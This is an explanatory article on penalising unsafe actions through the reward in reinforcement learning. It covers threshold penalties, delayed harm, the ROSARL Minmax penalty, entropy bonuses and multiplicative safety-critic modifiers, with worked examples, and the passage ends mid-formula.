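# Penalising unsafe actions through the reward: how it works in reinforcement learning and where it fails

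## What does it mean to make an agent safer by changing its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road junction or a factory floor, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers steer behaviour mostly by choosing the rewards, so an obvious way to discourage an unsafe action is to lower the reward whenever the agent takes it. This reduction is called a reward penalty.

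Designers often see the need for a penalty only once an agent already works fairly well. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, argue that a reward function typically captures the general trend of what a designer wants but cannot rule out every misstep. One of their examples is Aurora, a program that learned to control how fast a computer sends data over a network. Aurora does well overall, but it sometimes raises the sending rate when the network is already congested, or cuts it when most of the capacity is unused. Two agents can also earn similar total rewards while behaving quite differently, so a high total is weak evidence that an agent behaves well.

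### States, actions and returns

At each step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions of all the cars at a junction. The agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

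G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *Q-value* of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows a given policy from then on. An *optimal policy* achieves the highest expected return from every state. Under an optimal policy, the Q-value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the Q-value of the best action in the next state, averaged over chance events. Many learning algorithms estimate Q-values from experience and adjust the estimates to fit this relation more closely. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy or the Q-value estimates, because realistic problems have far too many states to list.

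Danger appears nowhere in these definitions. A harmful action counts against a policy only so far as it lowers the return.

### A short route and a long one

A small example shows most of what penalties do. Two routes lead from a starting state to a goal. The short route takes two steps, and its first action is flagged. A *flag* marks a state-action pair, or a whole output, as undesirable. It can be a hand-written rule, a human label or a trained classifier. The long route takes four steps and has no flagged actions. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

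| Route | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Short, first action flagged | 0, 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Long, nothing flagged | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 |

Computing the Q-values backwards from the goal gives the same figures. On the long route, the last step is worth 10, the step before it 9, the one before that 8.1, and the first step 7.29. At the start, the agent compares 9 for the flagged route with 7.29 for the long one, so without a penalty it takes the flagged route. It does so only because of discounting. With γ = 1, both routes would return 10 and an optimal policy could use either.

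A variant of the problem also subtracts 1 from the reward at every step, including the last, so reaching the goal gives 9. The short route then has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the long route 3.851. The flagged action still leads to the higher return, by a wider margin than before, but its immediate reward is now −1 instead of 0.

### Where a penalty enters the training loop

Training repeats a short loop many thousands of times. In outline:

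```
state = environment.reset()
repeat until the episode ends:
    action = policy(state)
    next_state, reward = environment.step(action)
    if flagged(state, action):       # added
        reward = reward - p          # added
    learner.update(state, action, reward, next_state)
    state = next_state
```

The two marked lines are the whole intervention. They run after the environment produces the reward and before the learner uses it. The amount p is an additive penalty. The learner receives only one number, so it cannot separate the task's contribution from the penalty's.

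Carmel and Katz change the reward at the same point as the outline, but they scale it instead of subtracting a penalty. They flag state-action pairs with a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases through a chain of yes-or-no questions. They multiply a flagged positive reward by a factor α between 0 and 1 (the *reward modifier*), and their code divides a flagged negative reward by α, which makes it more negative. The reward for an unflagged pair stays the same. The printed loop computes the reward from the previous state and action but then appears to test the current action for a flag. Anyone copying the pseudocode should make sure it tests the pair that earned the reward, because otherwise it will penalise the wrong action.

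Common software already lets programmers change the reward. Gymnasium is a Python library of training environments, and its documentation page *Reward Wrappers* describes a class that applies any function the programmer supplies to the environment's reward and passes the result to the learning code. The sample code doubles the reward in a pole-balancing task and adds 1, so a step worth 1 becomes worth 3. That function takes only the reward as input, but a safety penalty usually depends on what the agent did and in which state. A programmer can add such a penalty with the general class described in Gymnasium's *Wrappers*, which can transform the environment's whole step function. Wrappers leave the underlying code unchanged, and programmers can stack several of them.

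### Two black boxes

Engineers treat a component as a black box when they use it only through its inputs and outputs. In discussions of reward penalties, "black box" can refer to two different components, and readers can easily mistake claims about one for claims about the other.

Sometimes "black box" refers to the existing reward code. A designer may have inherited a reward function with half a dozen terms, plus extra signals added to speed up training. The designer can subtract the penalty from the final reward without reading how that reward was computed. Carmel and Katz use the term in this sense when they write that their method can combine with any reward-reshaping technique "as a black box" and so benefit from later improvements in those techniques.

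Designers can sometimes add a penalty to the reward while treating the learning algorithm as a black box. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used the same penalty with two different algorithms, PPO and SAC, without needing to rewrite either. PPO learns from experience gathered by the policy it is currently improving, while SAC can learn from actions chosen by a separate policy. Whenever the agent broke a safety constraint, the reward r in the recorded data became r + p, where p is a negative number, and the rest of the record stayed the same.

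Both arrangements are attractive for practical reasons. Reward functions for complex systems combine several goals, and adding a safety term risks upsetting a balance that took a long time to find. Learning algorithms are also intricate, and teams replace them as better ones appear. A penalty kept separate from the reward function and the learning algorithm can stay in place when either changes, and an engineer can switch it off to measure its effect.

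But code that fits together correctly does not guarantee that the agent will behave safely. The agent learns to prefer the route with the highest total reward, counting both old and new rewards. If the existing reward code, which nobody has opened, happens to give a bonus of 5 for the flagged action, a penalty of 5 only cancels that bonus, and the agent still takes the short route even though the software works as written.

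### Two purposes called "shaping"

The word "shaping" is similarly ambiguous. In its narrower sense, reward shaping means adding signals so that the agent learns the same behaviour sooner. In the two-route problem, the agent receives zero reward until it happens to reach the goal, and a small bonus for each step towards the goal would guide it earlier. This kind of shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged, which one family of methods, potential-based shaping, guarantees. A penalty on the flagged action is meant to change the ranking of policies so that the long route becomes the best one.

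The literature uses the same vocabulary for changing a reward to improve performance and changing it to make an agent safer. Carmel and Katz define reward reshaping as replacing the reward r with r + f, where an outside expert decides f. They say its usual aims are better performance and shorter training, then use it to discourage undesirable behaviour. Hamilton and colleagues also classify safety penalties as reward shaping, and distinguish them from "safe exploration", meaning methods that prevent every violation while the agent is still learning.

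The two purposes overlap in some problems. In one experiment, Carmel and Katz flagged a traffic-light controller for giving green to empty lanes while cars queued in others. As they point out, such choices already lowered the controller's reward, so the penalty pushed it towards behaviour the original reward favoured anyway. The running example is harder because the flagged action there increases the agent's reward. Success with the traffic lights is therefore limited evidence about how well penalties work against misbehaviour that the original reward favours.

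The designer's purpose doesn't determine the effect of a reward change either. Even adding the same amount to the reward for every action can change which behaviour is best. Hamilton and colleagues trained an agent to keep a pendulum upright and ended the episode as soon as the pendulum tipped too far. They added 5 to the reward at every step because, with mostly negative rewards, an agent might do best by letting the pendulum fall at once to avoid further losses.

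### Four meanings of "safe"

A *violation* is one occurrence of the behaviour the designer wants to prevent, whether or not the flag was raised. Calling an agent safe makes a claim about its violations, and people use "safe" to make at least four different claims.

The most demanding meaning in practice is that the agent commits no violations during training. This matters when the agent learns on real equipment, because a robot arm that tries random actions in a factory can damage itself or injure someone nearby. A penalty alone cannot prevent every violation, since the agent receives it only after taking the unsafe action. In the two-route problem, an agent that starts with no knowledge has to take the short route at least once to learn that it now carries a penalty. A neural network may generalise from that experience to similar states, but it still needs some initial violations to learn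 from. Preventing those requires a different mechanism, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out.

A second claim is that the agent commits no violations after training. This is close to the formal definition that Hamilton and colleagues adopt, under which a system operates safely if it satisfies every constraint at every moment of the period in question. This claim is hard to establish by testing. They ran each trained agent 100 times, but an agent that fails in 3% of runs would still complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

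Much of the evidence for penalties supports a weaker claim, that violations are few on average. (A constrained problem, which keeps cost separate from reward and sets a limit d on the expected cost, turns this into an exact requirement.) Hamilton and colleagues trained PPO agents to dock one simulated spacecraft with another in two dimensions under speed limits. A successful docking earned a reward of 1, and for the penalised agents each step over the limit subtracted at least 0.1, so ten such steps cancelled the docking reward. When tested with no protective mechanism, agents trained without the penalty averaged about 132 violations per run, and those trained with it about 1.1. The penalised agents also flew for longer, roughly 760 steps against 260, so the share of steps in violation fell from about a half to under 0.2%. They docked in 68% of runs, against 47% for the others.

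That is a very large improvement, but some violations remain. The standard deviation was 2.7, more than twice the average of 1.1, which suggests that violations clustered in some runs while many others had none. Whether this is good enough depends on how much harm a violation does. Carmel and Katz's stated aim is to reduce undesirable behaviour rather than eliminate it, and they leave the engineer to trade it off against performance.

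A low violation count can also mislead on its own, because an agent that drifts slowly and achieves nothing will break few speed limits. With SAC in the same docking task, the penalty cut violations from about 375 per run to about 18, but the penalised agents docked in only 0.5% of runs. The penalty is unlikely to be the cause, since the SAC agents trained without it never docked. Hamilton and colleagues attribute part of the problem to reward values that the environment's designers had chosen with PPO in mind.

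The last claim, that the optimal policy contains no flagged action, is about the reward function rather than the trained agent. In a small problem, anyone can check it on paper. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the optimal policy or that the flag marks the right actions. But where the claim is false, better training makes matters worse, because a more competent learner takes the flagged action more reliably. The claim is false in the running example, where the short route scores higher by 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. A penalty has to outweigh that difference before training can be expected to help.

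## How large must a subtracted penalty be?

In the two-route problem, subtracting p from the reward for the flagged action lowers the short route's return from 9 to 9 − p. The long route still returns 7.29, so an optimal policy takes it when 9 − p < 7.29, or p > 1.71. At p = 1.71, either route is optimal. This value of p is called the *threshold penalty*.

The threshold depends only on how much return the agent loses by avoiding the flagged action, not on how dangerous that action is. If the reward for reaching the goal is 20 instead of 10, the threshold doubles to 3.42. If the task instead subtracts 1 at every step, the threshold is 7.1 − 3.851 = 3.249, nearly twice the original. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour reduces the return very little, so a penalty of 0.2 is enough. A penalty that worked before someone changed the task reward may therefore be too small afterwards.

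The same reasoning covers any number of routes. For a given policy, let G be its return before penalties, and let N be the expected number of flags it raises, with a flag at t steps from now counting as γᵗ. The penalty lowers the policy's return to G − pN. If the best policy that raises no flags returns G₀, then p has to exceed

(G − G₀) / N

for every policy that does raise flags, and the threshold is the largest of these ratios. In the running example G − G₀ is 1.71 and N is 1. The threshold grows when flagged behaviour pays well, and it also grows when N is small. If the short route raised a flag on only one trip in ten, N would be 0.1 and the threshold 17.1. All this assumes that some policy raises no flags. Where none exists, a penalty can make flags rarer but cannot remove them.

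### Penalties that arrive late

N shrinks quickly as the penalty is delayed. Suppose the harm from the short route appears 50 steps after the decision, the flag marks the harm rather than the action, and the episode runs long enough for the agent to receive the penalty. At the moment of decision, the penalty is worth 0.9⁵⁰p, or about 0.00515p, so p must exceed about 332 to outweigh 1.71. With a delay of 100 steps, p must exceed about 64,000.

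The discount factor γ matters most here. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is still only about 0.33 at a delay of 50 steps, but for any γ below 1 it grows exponentially, because each extra step of delay multiplies it by 1/γ. A designer can avoid this by penalising the decision itself, but that requires knowing which decisions lead to harm, and often the designer can only recognise the harm when it happens.

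### A bound for harm that has become inevitable

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) show how to size the penalty in that situation in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state *irrecoverable* if no violation, such as a collision, has happened yet but no sequence of actions can now prevent one. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop. The engineer lists only the violations and does not have to work out which states are irrecoverable. The analysis assumes a deterministic environment in which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H∗ steps. For the car, H∗ is at most the time it takes to brake to a standstill.

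A violation puts the agent in an absorbing state, meaning one it can never leave, and there it receives −C at every step for ever. If all other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the bound is

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H∗ − r_max

and any C that satisfies it makes every safe action better than every unsafe one.

The proof compares two extremes. The most tempting unsafe action earns r_max for H∗ steps and then −C for ever, which gives a return of

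[r_max(1 − γ^H∗) − Cγ^H∗] / (1 − γ).

The lowest return a safe action can have is r_min / (1 − γ), from earning r_min at every step for ever. Requiring this to be larger than the unsafe return, cancelling the common factor and rearranging gives the bound. The bound ends in "− r_max" because −C replaces the task reward instead of being subtracted from it. Measured as a drop from the best available reward, the penalty is C + r_max, and it must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γ^H∗. This is the same as the late-penalty calculation, with the largest possible difference in reward in place of 1.71.

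For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound gives these values:

| Steps until harm, H∗ | γ^H∗ | Charge per step, C | Same loss in one payment, C/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.106 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 0.000043 | about 23,000 | about 2.3 million |

The penalties in the first two rows look small because the agent receives them at every step forever. Many simulators end the episode at a violation, so the penalty applies only once. A designer who took 0.106 from the formula and subtracted it once would be using a penalty 100 times too small. The tasks that Thomas and colleagues used also end at a violation, and their algorithm compensates by giving an unsafe next state a value of −C/(1 − γ).

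The lemma also seems to contain an off-by-one error. Its formal assumption counts H∗ from the irrecoverable state, but the action that enters this state takes one more step, which can also earn r_max. On that reading, the exponent should be H∗ + 1. With γ = 0.99 and H∗ = 10, the correction only raises C from 0.106 to 0.117. But with γ = 0.5, H∗ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the printed bound allows C = 2, which is too small. With that penalty, an unsafe action that earns 1 twice before the violation returns 0.5, while a safe action may return 0. The corrected bound requires C above 3.

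The bound is also very conservative, because it has to cover the worst combination of rewards. For the two-route problem with harm after 50 steps (rewards from 0 to 10, γ = 0.9), it gives the equivalent of a single penalty of about 19,300, while the exact threshold was 332. A designer who knew only the range of the rewards would therefore set a penalty about 58 times larger than necessary.

Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result and tested it on four simulated walking and running robots, where a violation usually meant falling over. The algorithm learns a model of the environment, simulates 10 steps ahead, and recomputes C after each episode from the smallest and largest rewards seen so far. They report returns comparable to those of several other safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. However, the formal guarantee does not apply to this version. It requires the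 agent to assume the worst of the possible next states under its model, but they used the average because assuming the worst was too conservative and hindered exploration. The computed C may also be too small if harm takes more than 10 steps to occur.

### When chance decides whether the agent fails

In a noisy environment an agent may fail whatever it does, so a guarantee that it always avoids harm is out of reach. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible from every starting state. They consider tasks without discounting in which each episode ends in a safe or an unsafe terminal state. On entry to an unsafe one, the agent receives the *Minmax penalty* in place of its usual reward:

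min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) D / C}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest task rewards. D is the *diameter*, the largest expected number of steps to end the episode, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end it. C is now the *controllability*, not the charge in the previous bound. For each pair of policies, we measure the difference in their chances of finishing safely at the state where that difference is largest. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. (Read literally, two equally safe policies would make C zero, so the definition only works for pairs that differ in safety.) C is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes depend more on chance and less on the agent's choices.

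The formula has the same structure as the ratio (G − G₀)/N. A riskier policy can gain at most about R_max − R_min per step, for at most D steps, and it raises the probability of failure by at least C. The penalty times C must therefore exceed (R_max − R_min)D.

A four-state chain shows the effect of noise. From the start, one action heads for an unsafe state next door. The other heads for an intermediate state, with the safe goal one step beyond it. Each step costs 1. Without noise, the agent reaches the unsafe state at a cost of 1 and the goal at a cost of 2, so entering the unsafe state has to cost more than 2 before the goal becomes the better choice. Now let q be the probability that the first move goes the wrong way, and also the probability that the agent gets stuck for a step in the intermediate state. At q = 0.4 and a penalty of x, heading for the goal returns −0.4x − 1.6 and heading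 for the unsafe state returns −0.6x − 1.07. The goal wins once 0.2x exceeds 0.53, so x has to exceed about 2.67. Repeating the calculation at other noise levels gives:

| Noise q | Controllability C | Exact threshold | Size of the Minmax penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 2.96 | 100 |

The Minmax penalty is large enough in every row, but it matches the threshold only when there is no noise.

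### Is the Minmax penalty exact?

Under the theorem in the 2023 paper, any reward below the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe (part i), and any reward above it makes the optimal policy unsafe (part ii), in both cases whatever the task rewards. If both parts were true, the formula would give the exact threshold for every task.

Part (ii) appears to be false as worded. An apparent counterexample is a room with an exit one step away that gives a reward of 1, and a corridor that gives −1 on entry and then leads into a pit. Rewards range from −1 to 1, the diameter is 2 and the controllability is 1, so the Minmax penalty is −4. If falling into the pit gives a milder reward of −2, leaving by the exit returns 1 and walking into the pit returns −3. The optimal policy is perfectly safe because the safe goal is also the easiest to reach. It would still be safe if the reward for the pit were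 0.

The chain also contradicts part (ii), since at q = 0.4 any penalty between 2.67 and 10 is milder than the Minmax penalty and still produces a safe policy. Nangue Tasse and colleagues computed optimal policies for the chain using a milder penalty that leaves out the diameter, and remarked that it was still enough for safety when the noise was close to 0.5. They took this as a sign that controllability matters more than diameter, but did not notice that it is also a counterexample to their theorem.

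A later version, the conference poster *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), omits the claim. It redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that leads to safe optimal policies "regardless of task rewards". Diameter and controllability now give only a lower and an upper bound on it. The new definition resolves the example of the room and the pit. A mild penalty is enough for that particular task, but another task in the same room might give a large reward for walking down the corridor, and the penalty has to be large enough to keep that task's optimal policies safe too. The poster also states that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

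### Estimating the penalty during training

Measuring D and C directly would mean examining every policy, so the 2023 paper uses a shortcut. During training the agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received, R_min and R_max, and the lowest and highest values its learning algorithm has estimated for any state, V_min and V_max. All four start at 0. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with

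min(R_min, V_min − V_max).

For example, if the estimated values run from −3 to 1, the replacement is −4. The shortcut treats controllability as 1, which is correct only without noise. In a noisy environment, accidents lower the value estimates, which increases the penalty. The penalty never shrinks again, because the algorithm computes it only from running minimums and maximums.

One test used a small grid where the agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 per step and had to avoid a lava square. A random action replaced the agent's choice with probability 0.25. The test compared a learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to −5. Agents trained with fixed penalties near 0 often ended in the lava, while those with penalties near −5 took longer to learn. The learned penalty gave a good compromise between the two. It grew when the experimenters added noise, but failures also became more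 common because the agent started next to the lava and could not always avoid slipping in.

In a harder test, using the simulated robot-navigation tasks of Safety Gym, a robot had to reach a series of goals among hazards. Touching a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The standard algorithm TRPO and two methods that handle safety as a separate cost all earned high returns but kept crashing, even with the cost limit at zero. TRPO with the learned penalty crashed far less often but earned lower returns, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues attribute to a task reward given at every step for moving towards the goal. In a simpler layout with one large hazard, extra noise made little difference to failures or returns.

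These results are good evidence that the shortcut works as a practical rule, and they don't depend on part (ii) of the theorem. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents the shortcut as a simple algorithm with no new settings to tune, and the abstract contains no claim of an exact threshold. The method as published in 2023 covers only unsafe states that end the episode, which excludes the two-route problem, where the agent carries on to the goal after the flagged action. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts as much as injuring a person.

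### Agents that keep some randomness

An ordinary optimal policy takes the better action however small the advantage, so a penalty just over the threshold stops it from taking the flagged action altogether. SAC and similar algorithms add a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's choices are, scaled by a setting called the *temperature*, T. The best policy under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), so every action keeps some probability, including the flagged ones.

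Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, work out what this means for penalties in deterministic environments. A large enough finite penalty gives the same solutions as forbidding violations outright, but only when there is no entropy bonus. With the bonus, some finite penalty still guarantees *δ-safety* for any probability δ above zero. This means that, wherever failure is still avoidable, the policy gives each action that would make failure inevitable a probability of at most δ.

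The two-route problem has only one choice, at the start, so the calculation is short. The probability of taking the flagged route is

1 / (1 + exp((p − 1.71)/T)).

When the penalty p equals the old threshold of 1.71, the agent still takes the flagged route half the time. To reduce that probability to δ, p must be at least 1.71 + T ln((1 − δ)/δ).

| Temperature T | p for δ = 10% | p for δ = 1% | p for δ = one in a million |
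|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.93 | 2.17 | 3.09 |
| 1 | 3.91 | 6.31 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 12.7 | 24.7 | 70.8 |

The general bound proved by Massiani and colleagues has the same form. The sufficient penalty rises in proportion to the temperature but only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so making a dangerous action very rare requires a fairly small increase in the penalty. In their experiments on a grid with a cliff, raising the temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty. When the penalty applies only at the failure itself, delay again increases the penalty needed, which grows exponentially with the longest time an agent can spend in states where failure is already certain. Massiani and colleagues suggest flagging those earlier states where possible.

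δ is a probability per action and per decision, which makes it easy to read too much into. An agent that faces one fatal option at each of 100 decisions, and takes it 1% of the time, fails at least once with a probability of about 63%. A common remedy is to train with randomness and then deploy the *mode* of the policy, meaning its most probable action in each state. The mode does become safe at a finite penalty. In the running example that penalty is 1.71 again.

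The entropy bonus also helps safety by steering the agent away from places where few safe actions remain. In one experiment, Massiani and colleagues rewarded a pendulum for leaning towards an angle it could not hold and subtracted a penalty of 90 if it tipped past 90 degrees. They trained the policies without disturbances, then tested their modes with random noise added to the actions. At one fairly strong noise level, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 kept the pendulum up in 16% of test episodes, while those trained at 0.5 kept it up in all of them. The high-temperature policies also earned less reward, because they held the pendulum more upright. In a second task, with a hopping robot, some agents trained at high temperatures stood still.

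In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to solve mathematics and coding problems while keeping its reasoning plausible according to a larger "teacher" model. If the average implausibility of any opening stretch of the answer exceeds a limit, the reward becomes −n from then on, much like the absorbing state in the car example. Their theorem shows that the optimal policy stays within the limit with probability 1 as n grows without bound, provided the limiting problem has an optimal policy of finite value, but it does not give a finite n that is large enough. A language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so in practice a finite n can make violations rare but will not rule them out.

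### The cheapest change that works

A designer may want to change the reward as little as possible, either to avoid disturbing the rest of the agent's behaviour or because the changes are real payments to someone. If every flagged action carries the same penalty p and the designer has a complete model of a small environment, finding the smallest sufficient p is straightforward. The designer computes the best return achievable without the flagged actions, then searches for the smallest p at which the best return in the penalised problem equals it.

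The overall change can be smaller if the designer can change each reward by a different amount. In the two-route problem, the designer could lower both rewards on the short route slightly and raise all four on the long one. If we measure size as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the smallest combination that works has a size of about 0.78, less than half the 1.71 that a single penalty needs. This combination is easy to find because only one route is acceptable.

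In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues study the general case. They look for the smallest change, measured in the same way, that makes every optimal or nearly optimal policy avoid the forbidden actions. They prove that even finding a change close to the smallest is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no efficient method can always come within a factor of, say, 50 of the smallest change in an environment with 10,000 state-action pairs. The factor that can be ruled out grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of pairs.

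The difficulty comes from the number of acceptable policies. Forcing an agent to adopt one particular policy is tractable, and researchers had already studied it as a form of attack on learning systems. But a designer who only wants to exclude certain actions may have exponentially many acceptable policies to choose from, each with its own smallest reward change. Banihashem and colleagues identify one easy case, in which actions don't influence which state comes next. The designer can then handle each state separately, lowering the rewards for forbidden actions where they are too high and raising the reward for the best permitted action. The two-route problem isn't such a case, because the first action determines which states the agent visits on its way to the goal.

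## How does multiplying the reward differ from subtracting from it?

An additive penalty subtracts the same amount p from every flagged reward. Carmel and Katz instead use a reward modifier α, which changes a flagged reward r to αr if it is positive or zero, and to r/α if it is negative. The rule needs two cases because multiplying a negative number by a fraction moves it towards zero. With α = 0.1, multiplication would turn a flagged reward of −1 into −0.1, and the agent would gain by triggering the flag, whereas division turns it into −10.

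For negative rewards, the paper's text multiplies the reward by a modifier of 1 or more, whereas its printed code divides by the modifier. Either version works if used consistently. But a programmer who sets the modifier to 10 for negative rewards and then runs the printed code will again turn −1 into −0.1.

Both cases are subtractions in another form:

αr = r − (1 − α)r  for r ≥ 0

r/α = r − (1/α − 1)|r|  for r < 0

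The α rule is therefore an additive penalty whose size depends on the original reward. The table gives that size for several rewards.

| Flagged reward r | Penalty at α = 0.5 | Penalty at α = 0.1 | Penalty at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 5 | 9 | 9.9 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| −100 | 100 | 900 | 9,900 |

A negative reward carries a penalty 1/α times as large as a positive reward of the same size. For a positive reward r, the penalty can never exceed r, so lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 changes it very little. For a negative reward, the same change makes the penalty 11 times larger. This is awkward for safety because designers need penalties mostly for dangerous actions that earn high rewards, and those rewards tend to be positive, where multiplication gives the smaller penalty.

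The game Snake, one of Carmel and Katz's test problems, shows the asymmetry. The agent gets 10 for eating an apple, 1 for moving closer to it, −1 for moving away and −100 for dying. A sudden turn is flagged if the snake was already heading for the apple and no obstacle was near. With α = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by 9 if the flagged turn takes the snake away from the apple, and by 0.9 if it brings the snake closer, which can happen when the apple lies diagonally ahead. The larger penalty for turning away may suit Snake, where that is the worse mistake, but the tenfold difference comes only from the sign of the original reward.

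When rewards are random, the penalty also depends on how much they vary. If a flagged action gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, its average reward is 0. With α = 0.1, the two rewards become 0.1 and −10, and the average falls to −4.95. A flagged action that always gives 0 has the same average before the penalty, but its reward doesn't change.

### The zero point and the scale

In the two-route problem, the flagged step has a reward of 0, so multiplying it has no effect, whatever the value of α. The agent still takes the short route. Subtracting just over 1.71 from the reward would have prevented this.

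When every step has a reward of −1, the same rule works. It changes the flagged step's reward to −1/α, so the short route returns 8.1 − 1/α. This is below the long route's 3.851 when α is less than about 0.235. If each step's reward is −0.1, α has to be below about 0.051. If the flagged step has a small positive reward of 0.1, the rule fails again, because the largest possible penalty is 0.1. A designer who changes the step reward for an unrelated reason can therefore make the safety penalty start or stop working without changing the penalty rule.

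Adding a constant to every reward has a similar effect. Suppose a designer adds 2 to all the rewards in Snake so that ordinary moves have a positive reward. A move towards the apple now earns 3 and a move away earns 1. With α = 0.1, the penalties are 2.7 and 0.9, so the larger penalty now falls on turns towards the apple instead of turns away from it. An additive penalty would have stayed the same for both.

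Multiplication has an advantage when all rewards change by the same factor. If both the goal reward and the step cost double, the additive threshold doubles from 3.249 to 6.498, but any α below 0.235 still works. This is useful when a team rescales rewards to suit a learning algorithm. If only part of the reward changes, α may need to change too. For example, if the goal reward alone doubles, α must be below about 0.168.

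Carmel and Katz call their choice of function "quite arbitrary" and say that an additive term could replace it. They recommend training several agents with different values of α and keeping the best. This is sensible because the effect of a given α depends heavily on the rewards, so a value that works on one task may not work on another. If the reward already contains a shaping bonus, the multiplier scales the bonus too.

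### What happens after the flagged step

Setting α to 0 removes only the positive reward for the flagged step itself. Suppose the first action on the short route earns a reward of 3. The route then returns 3 + 9 = 12, and setting α to 0 lowers this to 9, which is still more than the safe route's 7.29. When the reward is positive, the rule can work only if the rest of the route after the flagged step is worth less than the safe alternative. When the reward is negative, the rule divides it by α, so a small enough α makes the loss as large as the designer wants, though the printed code would divide by zero at α = 0.

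Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, address this by making the multiplier depend on the future. They replace each reward with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) · Qᶜ(s, a)

where Qᶜ comes from a *safety critic*, a neural network that estimates how safe the rest of the episode will be. The paper first describes Qᶜ as the probability of an *unsafe* trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions. This must be a slip. The worked explanation beside it treats Qᶜ = 0 as certain violation and Qᶜ = 1 as no violation, and the formal definition makes Qᶜ the probability of a safe one. With the first reading, the formula would pay the agent only for being dangerous.

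An episode becomes unsafe when its total cost exceeds a limit, and the agent's state includes the cost so far. Once the agent has exceeded the limit, Qᶜ stays at 0 and every later reward becomes 0. In the two-route problem, if one flagged action exceeds the limit, the short route returns 0 instead of 9. The agent therefore takes the long route, even though the flagged step itself earns no reward.

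Multiplying by a probability is less effective against gambles. In one of Mhamed and Gu's examples, a risky action ends in violation half the time. The published figures imply a reward of 200 for this action and 20 for the safe one. After multiplication the risky action is still worth 100, so the agent takes it. Mhamed and Gu fix this by raising Qᶜ to a power k. At k = 4 the risky action is worth only 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5, so the agent chooses the safe one. The exponent k plays the same role as p in additive penalties, and it too may have to be large. If the risky action ends in violation only 1% of the time and its reward is ten times that of the safe one, k has to exceed about 229 for the agent to choose the safe action.

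According to their theorem, when rewards are never negative and k goes to infinity, the optimal policy is certain to be safe. This appears to be false as worded. Suppose that the first action on the short route now causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to the goal. An agent that avoids the violation is completely safe at the second step, so Qᶜ is 1 there and the reward of 10 counts in full for any k. The short route returns 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, still more than the longer route's 7.29. The exponent reduces only rewards that arrive while the danger lies ahead, so the expected reward at the goal falls only by the 10% chance of failing to reach it.

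A very large k also causes trouble where no policy is perfectly safe, because every reward shrinks to 0 and the agent has nothing to learn from. The same happens at the start of training if every episode is unsafe. Mhamed and Gu's final method therefore also subtracts a term, β(1 − Qᶜᵏ)c, where c is the immediate cost and β sets the term's weight. When every action is unsafe, the agent can still learn from this term which ones do less harm.

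They compared it with four other safe-learning methods on four tasks for a simulated ball: circling, reaching, gathering and running. Its final returns were similar to the others' on most tasks and clearly higher on gathering. Measured unsafe behaviour was lower during training and fell below the limit sooner. These results are averages over four training runs with one simple robot, so they are encouraging but limited evidence.

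### Negative rewards under a look-ahead multiplier

Multiplying by Qᶜ has the same problem with signs as multiplying by α. A reward of −1 becomes 0 when Qᶜ = 0, so a dangerous action removes the loss. Mhamed and Gu avoid this by adding a constant that makes every reward non-negative. In tasks where the agent can end the episode, the constant also changes how much a long episode is worth.

Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, use two cases instead. Their critic, Q_safe, estimates the discounted probability of *failure*, despite its name. The modified reward is

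(1 − λQ_safe) · r  for r ≥ 0

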